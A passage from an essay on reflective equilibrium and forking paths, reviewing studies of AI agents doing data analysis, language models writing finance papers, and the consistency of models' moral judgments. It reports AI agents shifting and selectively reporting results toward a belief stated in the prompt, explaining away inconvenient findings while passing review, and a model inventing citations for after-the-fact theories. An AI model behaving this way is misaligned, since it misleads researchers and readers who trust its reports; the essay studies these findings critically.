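For example, the ban on killing, taken alone, scores 1 on both account and systematicity. It loses two of the initial commitments, so its faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or 0.918. With the published weights, its total is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.918 = 0.992.

A person who cares most about a simple theory therefore gives up two of her five verdicts. Faced with the same lifeguard and trolley cases, a person who cares more about keeping her original verdicts may keep all five and accept a contradiction, which the model does not count as an equilibrium.

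Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points with the published weights. It reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs, and 75% of those runs ended in a full equilibrium, which is about 71% of all runs. When they kept the four starting points from their examples and varied the weights at random, about 57% of runs ended in a full equilibrium. Even a computer that follows the method exactly does not always reach full coherence, at least when the rules are fixed beforehand.

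They leave open how to choose the weights. One of their suggestions is to look for weights that give the results defenders of reflective equilibrium expect. That may help to describe the method, but using it to support a moral view would repeat the psychologists' mistake of choosing the analysis for its result. To limit its degrees of freedom, the model also leaves out how firmly the person holds each commitment, so a realistic version would offer even more choices.

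Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that every member of a community could reach equilibrium, but the community would rarely converge on a small number of views. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* points out that all these models use very simple sets of beliefs. Real moral outlooks are much larger, so there are probably more equilibria that people could reach.

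### Philosophers and the order of cases

People also choose the order in which they consider cases, perhaps without noticing. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The cases concerned whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and whether luck can affect how much blame a person deserves.

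People who considered the trolley switch first tended to approve of throwing it and then condemn pushing a man off a footbridge. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. These order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups, and restricting the analysis to people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics did not reduce them overall.

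Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The order of the earlier cases substantially affected which principles philosophers endorsed. This is a more serious problem for reflective equilibrium than unstable verdicts, because we are supposed to use principles to find mistaken verdicts. If the order of the cases influences both principles and verdicts, the two can agree for a reason unrelated to morality.

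Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that encouraging reflection did not reduce the effects of order, or of framing, such as whether a description mentions lives saved or lives lost. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the specific issues in question, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. But a pause during a survey is much shorter than the years a philosopher might spend on a theory, so the experiment does not show that long reflection would fail too.

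A language model also receives cases in some order, and the order may affect its output. But unlike a philosopher, it can start again with no memory of the previous attempt. Five cases have 120 possible orders, and we could run the model on all of them.

### Thousands of AI analysts

Psychologists and social scientists have studied forking paths by giving many teams the same data. In one well-known project, 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. Such projects can take years to organize, so they are rare.

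In 2026 two groups of researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four models and three datasets, including the one on referees. They gave each agent one of five kinds of instructions: a neutral request, a statement that the hypothesis was probably false, a statement that it was probably true, or one of two requests to search for supporting evidence. The more extreme of those two requests added "I DONT CARE HOW".

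Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed a check by another AI for serious faults. Agents with identical data and the same quantity to estimate still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. Compared with the skeptical instructions, the most extreme ones raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Removing the faulty analyses narrowed this gap but did not close it. Just telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

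Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that stating a belief to an AI agent could be enough to change the result it reported. They told some agents that immigration reduces support for the welfare state and others that immigration increases it, then asked all of them to analyze the same survey rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposed views on immigration.

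The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew as they searched and again when they chose what to report. This may explain why the two studies disagree about the effect of beliefs, since Miao and colleagues required every agent to search through many analyses, which gave its assigned belief more opportunities to influence the result. The agents also explained away inconvenient results. Two of them found nearly the same negative association in a simple analysis. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and made a further adjustment.

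Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The gap between the groups shrank to about 40% of its previous size, and the remaining gap could only have come from the agents' choices.

Reviewers could not easily tell that anything was wrong. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. Likewise, a moral philosopher who reads a finished system can check whether the principles imply the verdicts and whether each revision is reasonable, but not how many other reasonable revisions would have led to a different system.

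### Fixing the choices in advance

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they see the data. It also stops them from presenting a theory they wrote after seeing the results as a prediction. According to Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), hundreds of psychologists had adopted it by then, and some leading journals required authors to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions.

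Someone who wants a language model to systematize her intuitions could similarly list her judgments, rate how firmly she holds each, and decide how to weigh simplicity against fit and when to stop, all before seeing any principles. She could then no longer relax a rule because she disliked the answer it gave.

Preregistration works only if the philosopher has not already seen the results, and most philosophers know which principles fit which famous cases. With a fast model, anyone could also try a hundred plans in an afternoon and register the one that worked. The plan would be more convincing if it applied to new cases that she had not yet judged.

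A plan can also be too rigid. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to leave room for new arguments. If a good objection occurs to her halfway through, she should take it seriously but also report what the original plan would have produced. Simmons and colleagues similarly welcome exploratory research, as long as researchers report it as exploratory or repeat the successful study exactly.

They rejected another remedy, requiring a lower p-value from researchers who had more choices. Nobody knows how many choices contributed to a given result, and setting the size of the correction would introduce another choice. Penalties for complexity would be just as hard to apply to a moral equilibrium, because nobody can tell from the finished principles how many revisions the person considered.

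### Reporting every reasonable combination

The other remedy is to run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. One philosopher could hardly do this alone. Suppose she considers three lists of judgments, two ways of rating their firmness, four wordings, three sets of weights and two orders of cases. That makes 144 combinations, which would take her twelve years at a month each.

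When AI makes it cheap to search for a convenient system, reporting the inconvenient ones is cheap too. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try its 100 statistical models. If finding each of the 144 moral equilibria cost as much as that whole run, finding all of them would cost about $240.

Miao and colleagues used their agents' analyses to check the human ones. They spent about $100 to collect 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. For each human result, they calculated an "m-value", which is twice the share of these analyses that were at least as extreme in the same direction. If researchers had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results.

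We could assess a moral equilibrium in a similar way. Suppose someone publishes a system on which eating meat is permissible. If 130 of the 144 combinations of choices lead to that conclusion, it does not depend much on the choices she made. If only six do, we should ask why she chose one of those six.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights in their model yield exactly the same best views, then every mixture of those weights does too. Someone who wants to show that her view does not depend on the weights can therefore test a few extreme settings without testing everything in between.

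Full reporting has limits, though, because someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable and can do that selectively. She may also overlook some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues compared their agents' choices with a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items were not on it, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. A model may also give different answers to the same request. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found this in a data analysis and recommends running the same task many times and using models from at least two companies.

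The share of combinations that support a conclusion is also not the probability that the conclusion is true. If we added 50 slightly different wordings of one principle, the share would change even though we had learned nothing about ethics. Some options may be clearly better than others, in which case we should argue for those instead of counting all options equally. If all 144 combinations start from the same prejudiced verdicts, the prejudice may remain in all of them.

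### What an honest report would contain

Simmons and colleagues reprinted the Beatles study with everything they had left out. We can do the same for Oona. Her short report might be that her convictions are in equilibrium with her roughly Rawlsian principle. A full report would add the following:

- **Judgments:** She should report what happens if she puts back the conviction about the US economy.
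- **Firmness:** She should disclose that her result depends on trusting her moral convictions more than her belief that nobody is truly responsible for anything.
- **Principles:** She should describe the utilitarian principle she rejected and list the convictions it fitted.
- **Revisions:** She should give the old and new wordings of the four convictions she changed, and state whether she had any reason for each change apart from making it fit.
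- **Order and stopping:** She should report the order in which she considered the convictions, and why she stopped at the second principle when she could have looked for a third.
- **Use of AI:** If a model helped her, she should name it, publish the instructions she gave it and include the drafts she rejected. Bertran and colleagues argue that scientists should publish their prompts just as they publish their data and code.
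- **Other routes:** She should report how many of the other reasonable combinations led to the same principle, which choices changed the result, and how well the same procedure fitted scrambled verdicts.

The full version of the Beatles study would have been almost impossible to publish, because nobody would have believed it. Oona's full report would be less damaging, since she may have had good reasons for many of her choices. But what readers learned from it would depend on their own views. Someone who is surer than Oona that nobody is responsible for anything would learn that her equilibrium gives them little reason to accept her principle.

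## Hundreds of finance papers with theories added afterwards

Oona's full report could also include her reasons for the principle she kept, but a language model could probably write good-sounding reasons for almost any principle. Two finance researchers have shown how easily a model can do this for patterns in stock returns. Finance is a useful comparison because researchers can use later returns to check whether patterns that came with a theory lasted longer than patterns that did not.

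### From 31,460 signals to 96

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, searched company accounts for signals that predict which stocks will do well. A signal is a number calculated for each company, such as its current assets divided by its earnings. To test one, a researcher ranks companies by it and checks whether buying the stocks at one end of the ranking and betting against those at the other would have made money.

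Novy-Marx and Velikov had no theory about which signals would work. They created signals by dividing accounting items, or the yearly changes in them, by other accounting items, then discarded those that failed at each step below.

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| None | 31,460 |
| Does not duplicate another signal | 29,315 |
| Covers at least 30 stocks at a time | 25,852 |
| Has data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
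| Has at least 30 years of data | 17,074 |
| Top and bottom tenths of stocks earned different returns | 7,102 |
| So did the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| The difference remains when companies on the New York Stock Exchange set the boundaries between fifths | 808 |
| It remains when larger companies count for more | 640 |
| Six well-known influences on returns do not account for it | 183 |
| Closely related published signals do not account for it | 96 |

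The statistical tests all use past returns, so a signal that passes one test by chance will tend to pass the next. Some of the 96 signals may have survived by chance.

### Several theories for each signal

In Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Velikov said that in late 2023 he realized language models "might be really good at coming up with stories" about such patterns. He and Novy-Marx first had GPT-3.5 Turbo name the signals, and it called current assets divided by earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin".

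Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote three papers about each signal, using a report of the signal's statistical results. For the introductions, Novy-Marx and Velikov prompted it to propose economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns and to cite established work. Once the statistics were ready, each paper took less than a minute. Most of the citations were appropriate, but Claude invented some. Novy-Marx and Velikov credited the papers to a fictitious author, I. M. Harking.

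The figures changed when the *Journal of Economic Literature* published the work as Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. Penn State reports the number of papers and the model used for this version.

| | 2025 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 96 | 95 |
| Papers about each signal | 3 | 4 |
| Total papers | 288 | 380 |
| Model that wrote them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.1 |

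The difference of one signal may be a counting error. The working paper reports 96 signals, but its appendix lists 95 and skips a letter in the labels. The larger change is the addition of a fourth paper about each signal.

Many of the 95 signals are also variants of one another. In the appendix, 37 are the change in a company's common stock divided by another item, and 22 are the change in its long-term debt issuance divided by another item. This is hard to see from the names. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the name "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" to the change in common stock divided by the cost of goods sold, although this doesn't measure inventory and the prompt had ruled out the word "ratio". The prompt for the introduction then identified the signal by that name. If Claude relied on the name, it explained the returns by something the signal doesn't measure.

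For the four-paper version, Novy-Marx and Velikov assigned a theoretical framework to each of three papers and left the fourth unrestricted. In the first framework, information spreads slowly among investors, so prices take time to adjust. The second, production-based pricing, starts from companies' investment decisions. The third, consumption-based pricing, starts from investors' wish to own assets that keep their value in hard times.

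All three are flexible. The table below gives invented examples of how each could explain why companies that issue a lot of stock later earn lower returns, and how each could explain the opposite.

| Framework | Why returns would be lower | Why returns would be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion of information | Managers sell stock when they expect bad news, and investors are slow to realize it | Managers sell stock to pay for promising projects, and investors are slow to notice |
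| Production-based pricing | Companies raise money to invest when investors are content with low returns | New factories bring fixed costs, which make profits riskier, so investors demand higher returns |
| Consumption-based pricing | These stocks hold up well in recessions, so investors accept lower returns | These stocks do badly in recessions, so investors demand higher returns |

If Claude can defend either direction equally well, a convincing defence of the direction in the data isn't evidence that the pattern is real. Novy-Marx and Velikov could have tested this by giving Claude some reports with the direction reversed or reports on signals that had failed the screen. In the working paper, Claude explained only signals that had passed, so we don't know how much worse it would have done with the others.

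The three frameworks also compete with one another. If one of them gives the main reason a signal works, then the papers that use the other two, at least 190 of the 380, are wrong about the main reason, however well they read.

Penn State calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from human research, but the working paper reports no test of whether readers can tell them apart. Novy-Marx and Velikov still planned to check the citations and were considering asking finance professors whether the explanations made economic sense.

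### Hypothesizing after the results are known

The psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term "HARKing" (hypothesizing after the results are known) in 1998 to criticize researchers who form a hypothesis after seeing their results and then present it as if they had held it all along. Readers will think the hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, when the researchers chose it because it fitted the results.

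Novy-Marx and Velikov think finance journals encourage this. Referees and editors often require an "economic story" from someone who has found an interesting pattern, even if others are better able to explain it.

They also point out that few important discoveries began with a hypothesis and then a test. According to legend, Newton thought of gravitation after he saw an apple fall. The apple was poor evidence for his theory, because he had devised the theory to explain it. But the theory also had implications for the tides and the orbits of planets, which he could not adjust to suit himself.

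Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore recommend judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes. For example, if a signal works because information spreads slowly, it might work better for small companies that few people follow. Such a prediction does little to support the story if the author already knows the result, and Claude had been given a detailed statistical report. Novy-Marx and Velikov say that Claude consistently developed testable hypotheses that matched the results, but we would expect that from an author who had already seen them.

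### Whether theories helped before language models

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* compares signals from academic journals with signals that a computer found by brute force. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann first posted the paper in 2022 and revised it in December 2025.

For each of about 200 published signals, they searched 29,000 accounting ratios for those that would have predicted returns, with a t-statistic above 2, in the years the original researchers had studied. A t-statistic here is an average return divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. About 6,000 ratios passed each time. If all the ratios had been useless, about 1,500 would have passed by luck, so many of the 6,000 probably reflected something real.

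Chen and colleagues then compared the signals' returns after the original study period, scaling each signal so that it had earned 1% a month during that period. In the June 2024 version of the paper, the published signals went on to earn 0.53% a month and the mined ones 0.51%, so years of academic work and peer review had added 0.02 percentage points.

Using only data from 1963 to 1980, the computer also found many of the same signals as academics, including ones based on investment, debt, inventories and the issue of new stock. Academics published some of these only decades later. Companies whose common stock had increased most earned lower returns, so the middle column of the table of invented explanations has the right direction.

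The December 2025 revision keeps the main result, that published and mined signals both retain about half of their predictive power. This holds for many categories of research, including work that explains returns by risk or by a model of market equilibrium. Only research that took no position on why a signal worked showed signs of doing better. In one such paper, from 1981, Rolf Banz found that small companies earned higher returns and admitted that "it is not at all clear why".

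In an earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues, the 34 signals that journal articles had attributed to risk lost about 66% of their returns after the study period, and the others lost 43%. The gap was only marginally significant, but the risk-based signals had clearly declined. Risk-based theories had seemed especially likely to identify returns that would last. Investors who learn that a stock earns more because it is risky should still want to be paid for the risk, whereas an extra return that comes from investors' mistakes should disappear once they notice.

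A defender of those theories could say that the risks themselves had diminished, and Chen and colleagues allow for this possibility. The explanations could then still be right, but they would not have helped investors predict which returns would last.

### Objections to the comparison

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that finance theory is "in even more trouble than we had thought". Several reasons support a milder conclusion.

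Publication may have made the published signals less profitable, because investors who read about a signal and trade on it push prices towards the level at which it no longer makes money. Even if journals had selected better signals, trading could have removed their advantage over the mined ones. Chen and colleagues cannot separate this effect from other causes of decline, such as the spread of fast internet access. But investors may also have traded on many of the mined signals, which often concerned the same things as the published ones. Trading is also a less convincing explanation for the decline of signals that supposedly reward people for taking risks.

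The study also provides little evidence about theories that came before the data. If Novy-Marx and Velikov are right about referees, many of the published theories were added afterwards. A researcher who derived a signal from a theory and only then looked at returns might do better, but perhaps few published papers were produced that way. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to research published between 1973 and 2016.

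Chen and colleagues have also changed their interpretation of the risk-based group. An early version of their paper reported that risk-based signals lost 65% of their returns after publication, while other signals lost 50%. The June 2024 abstract said that peer review "systematically mislabels mispricing as risk". The latest abstract drops that claim and says only that such research does about as well as data mining. The more cautious wording seems right, since the group is small and the researchers had to decide from each paper's text whether it belonged there.

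The mined signals also depended on some economic knowledge. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which nobody would expect to matter. They grouped stocks by first, second and third letter and compared all 3,160 pairs of groups. Some pairs passed the same statistical test, but their returns afterwards averaged about zero. Accounting ratios did better because accountants had designed the underlying items to describe the condition of a business. Knowing generally where to look therefore helped, even though a specific explanation of each signal added little.

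A theory can be true without improving predictions. It may explain why a signal works or help a government decide whether to intervene. The study doesn't test those uses, but it removes one common reason for believing the explanations, the expectation that signals with a good theory would last longer.

### What later returns can settle

Someone could have written a theory for the ticker letters too. Investors who read down an alphabetical list might buy too much of whatever comes first, so stocks beginning with A would become overpriced and earn less later. If those stocks had earned more instead, the theorist could have said the extra attention was still driving their prices up. Later returns showed that the ticker signals were luck, whether or not anyone had a theory about them.

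This test is slow for any single signal. Chen and colleagues put the typical month-to-month variation in returns at 3.5 percentage points, while the average published signal earned about 0.37% a month after its study period. At those figures, the average return would need about 30 years of new data to reach twice its standard error. The data behind the 95 AI-explained signals end in 2023, so we may not know until the 2050s whether a typical one works. Chen and colleagues could reach a conclusion sooner because they pooled about 200 signals.

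In ethics, a model could likewise write Kantian, utilitarian and religious defences of the same principles. These defences may not count as evidence even if they meet Daniels's requirement that background theories have an independent basis. The finance frameworks had an independent basis, since economists had developed them long before anyone looked at these signals. They still added little support, because an author could choose among several frameworks and adapt each to fit the result. A background theory in ethics gives real support only if it could have conflicted with the principles.

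But moral philosophers have no agreed equivalent of later returns. Supporters and opponents of a financial theory accept the same figures for what a stock earned, and no theorist decides what those figures will be. Someone who tests their moral principles on new cases has to judge those cases themselves. Later public opinion is another possible test, though people disagree about whether moral opinion improves over time. Even if observation shows that a tax reduced poverty, it can't settle whether reducing poverty matters more than letting people keep what they earn.

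In both finance and ethics, belief in a theory can change the later evidence for it, but usually in opposite directions. When investors believe in a signal, they trade on it and make it less profitable, so a popular financial theory becomes harder to confirm. People who believe a moral theory may start to judge new cases by it, and their verdicts will then agree with it more often, whether or not it is true.

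## Language models' moral explanations tested for consistency

The argument from easy coherence assumes that a capable language model could find principles to fit almost any set of moral intuitions. Someone who says that models can produce moral coherence on demand might mean any of three things:

- A model can write a persuasive explanation of one verdict. If we ask why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, it might answer that nobody may use a person merely as a means.
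- A model can give consistent verdicts on many cases. Its answers stay the same when we list the options in a different order, and if it rates A worse than B and B worse than C, it rates A worse than C.
- A model can state principles that yield the verdicts. Someone who had only the principles and a description of the surgeon's case could work out the answer.

The argument needs principles that yield the verdicts, but a model could explain every verdict well without having such principles. For example, it might condemn a surgeon for using one patient as a means to save five, then approve of turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, where the rescuer also uses one person to save five, and explain both verdicts well.

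### Explanations of single verdicts

The most favourable evidence comes from Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Even strong models had scored only about 60–75% when they wrote open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while those from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%.

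The models also found points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They attribute some of the earlier low scores to the philosophers' wording. When they had models rewrite the 44% of criteria that seemed too specific, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 71% to 89%. Scores may have risen partly because general criteria are easier to meet, and models did both the rewriting and the scoring.

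Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether a model's final recommendation coheres with the way it weighed the considerations. But a model that can list the considerations on every side of a dilemma could use them to defend more than one answer.

Models can also argue from opposed theories on request. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They then had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each dilemma from five positions: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory.

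Models use elevated moral language almost regardless of the question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. Other models then sorted the more than 600 responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people's reasoning. Even Ministral 8B, one of the smallest models, had an average stage of 5.2.

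### Whether the explanation matches the choice

If a model's principles produce its verdicts, its explanations should not depend much on whether it writes them before or after it decides. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. The model reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained its choice afterwards in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness.

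| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Share of the possible extra lives that the model saved | 79% | 64% |

Reasoning before a choice was, on average, almost evenly balanced between deontological and consequentialist arguments, although the abstract describes it as mainly deontological. More oddly, models that chose first saved fewer people but appealed more often to good consequences when explaining their choices. Samway and colleagues suspect that these models chose by associations learned in training and constructed a justification afterwards.

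The averages don't establish this, because the model's choices differed as well as its reasons. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals will naturally mention the doctor's future contribution, no matter when it explains itself. A better test would compare the reasons only in dilemmas where the model made the same choice both times.

Kasat and colleagues compared explanations with choices more directly. The two broadly matched in most models, but some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The gap was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length.

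This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. One of the study's charts treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. Under that scoring, a model that tells a patient the truth out of respect for her would wrongly appear to contradict itself.

Models that agree with people about moral verdicts may not share their principles. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) studied 500 cases and found that models and human annotators appealed to different grounds, such as harm, respect or what people deserve, even when their verdicts matched.

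### Contradictions between related answers

The widely varying contradiction rates in *Incoherent by Design?* come from a small experiment with four scenarios and three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They translated the models' answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to questions from the same school.

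The 78% figure comes from one scenario, in which someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Seven of the nine pairs of deontological answers about this scenario conflicted. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

Some of these conflicts are debatable. One question about the mother included the claim that lying violates a universal duty. Another included the claim that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama answered the first that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and the second that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The study counts these answers as conflicting, but someone could easily accept both. On the other hand, three questions per school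 gave each model few opportunities to contradict itself.

### Ranking seven kinds of wrong

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret a model's prose. They showed five models short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restrictions on liberty and violations of sanctity. The models had to choose the worse act in every pair. The researchers used six sets of descriptions at different levels of severity. Each model judged every set twice, with the order within each pair reversed the second time, for a total of 12 tests per model and 60 overall.

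A model passed a test if the seven wrongs could be ranked so that, in every pair, the model was more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Models passed 36 of the 60 tests. On a stricter version, which required them to choose the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair, they passed eight. GPT-5.2 had six of those eight passes and also did best on the easier version, passing ten of 12 tests.

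A pass rate of 60% is far above chance. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ possible patterns of choices, about 2.1 million, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that chose at random within each pair would pass about once in 416 attempts, so the models' choices clearly had some structure.

That structure need not be moral. A model that always picked the longer description would pass every time, if no two were the same length. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat a ranking as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

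Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok rated physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

But this standard is also demanding, because one changed choice can alter a ranking. If each of the 21 choices had an independent 9% chance of changing with the order, about 86% of rankings would change, which is close to the observed share. People might not do much better on this measure. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas a week apart, 14% switched sides on a typical dilemma.

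Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all 12 tests, as many researchers do. For four of the five models, the averaged answers fit a ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. So someone who checks a moral system by running a model on the same cases in many orders and averaging the results may get a coherent outlook that the model never produced in any single run.

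### When a changed verdict is reasonable

A model can change its verdict between similar cases without contradicting itself. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant details to dilemmas about breaking a rule, such as changing anonymous hostages into the agent's own family. Across 22 models, most changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were 8 to 12 points.

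If a model holds that we owe more to our families, it should treat the two hostage cases differently. If it has also said that everyone's life counts equally, the shift needs an explanation. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether they are consistent in the sense that matters for reflective equilibrium, because that depends on the model's principles.

### One kind of consistency without the others

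De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learned to argue better would also judge better. They had Gemma-4 4B write several arguments about each dilemma and compare them in pairs, then trained it to write more arguments like the winners. On 680 difficult dilemmas from another source, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time after.

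Its other results did not improve. In a test that presented everyday conflicts from each person's side, the model sided with the narrator in 45% of cases before training and 44% afterwards. It became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The improvement did not require training. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the order changed. With four arbitrary examples, it did so 4.3% of the time. If a few unrelated examples can remove most of a model's sensitivity to order, passing an order test is little evidence that the model has better principles.

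A model may also act against its own verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests for this by asking a model what someone else ought to do, then putting the model itself in a matching situation and recording what it does. A moral system that fits all of a model's stated verdicts could still fail to describe its behaviour.

### Whether newer models will do better

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and several used small or older ones.

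| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | Models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 |
| Kasat and colleagues | 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout |
| *Incoherent by Design?* | GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Zhu and Lazar | Large models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several small ones |
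| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Gemma-4 4B, with Gemma-4 31B for comparison as a judge |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek V3 |

Stronger models appear to be more consistent. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked Gemma models which of two arguments was better, reversing the order changed the small model's answer 23% to 35% of the time, depending on how close the arguments were in quality. The larger model's answer changed 3% to 17% of the time. GPT-5.2's lead in the ranking test also suggests that stronger models are more consistent.

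The trend is not uniform, though. In *Incoherent by Design?*, the oldest of the three models, Mistral 7B, had the fewest conflicts. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less to added context than their predecessors, while newer open models reacted more.

Longer reasoning might also make models more consistent. Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's choice before it wrote any reasoning, so their results may understate what the models can do. But when Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning on as a check, it only marginally changed how much context shifted the verdicts.

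### Principles for verdicts that someone else supplies

These experiments all examine a model's own verdicts and explanations. The argument from easy coherence concerns a different skill, finding principles for verdicts that a person supplies. A model whose own verdicts change with the order of the options might still write good principles for a fixed list of someone else's verdicts.

Some work infers written principles from people's preferences, but no published experiment appears to have given a language model one person's moral intuitions, then an opposed set and a scrambled set, and asked it to systematize each. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how principles, considered judgments and background theories could constrain one another in a language model, but it is a conceptual paper.

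Such a system would be much harder to produce than an explanation of one verdict, because errors accumulate. Suppose a model writes principles for 200 verdicts, and each verdict independently has a 95% chance of following from them. The chance that all 200 follow is about 0.004%. It rises to 13% if each verdict has a 99% chance, and to 82% if each has a 99.9% chance. A modest gain in reliability could therefore make full coherence routine. A patient user could reach it sooner by having the model check its principles against every case and revise them where they fail.

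A model's success in meeting a demanding standard of consistency would support a set of moral intuitions only if models failed more often with mistaken ones. They may instead fail more often with unfamiliar ones. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models already reproduced the usual distinction between diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it. Philosophers have published many principles for those cases, which a model can reuse. It might do worse with an outlook that nobody has defended in print, even a correct one, and do well with a nineteenth-century slaveholder's, because slaveholders published defences of slavery.

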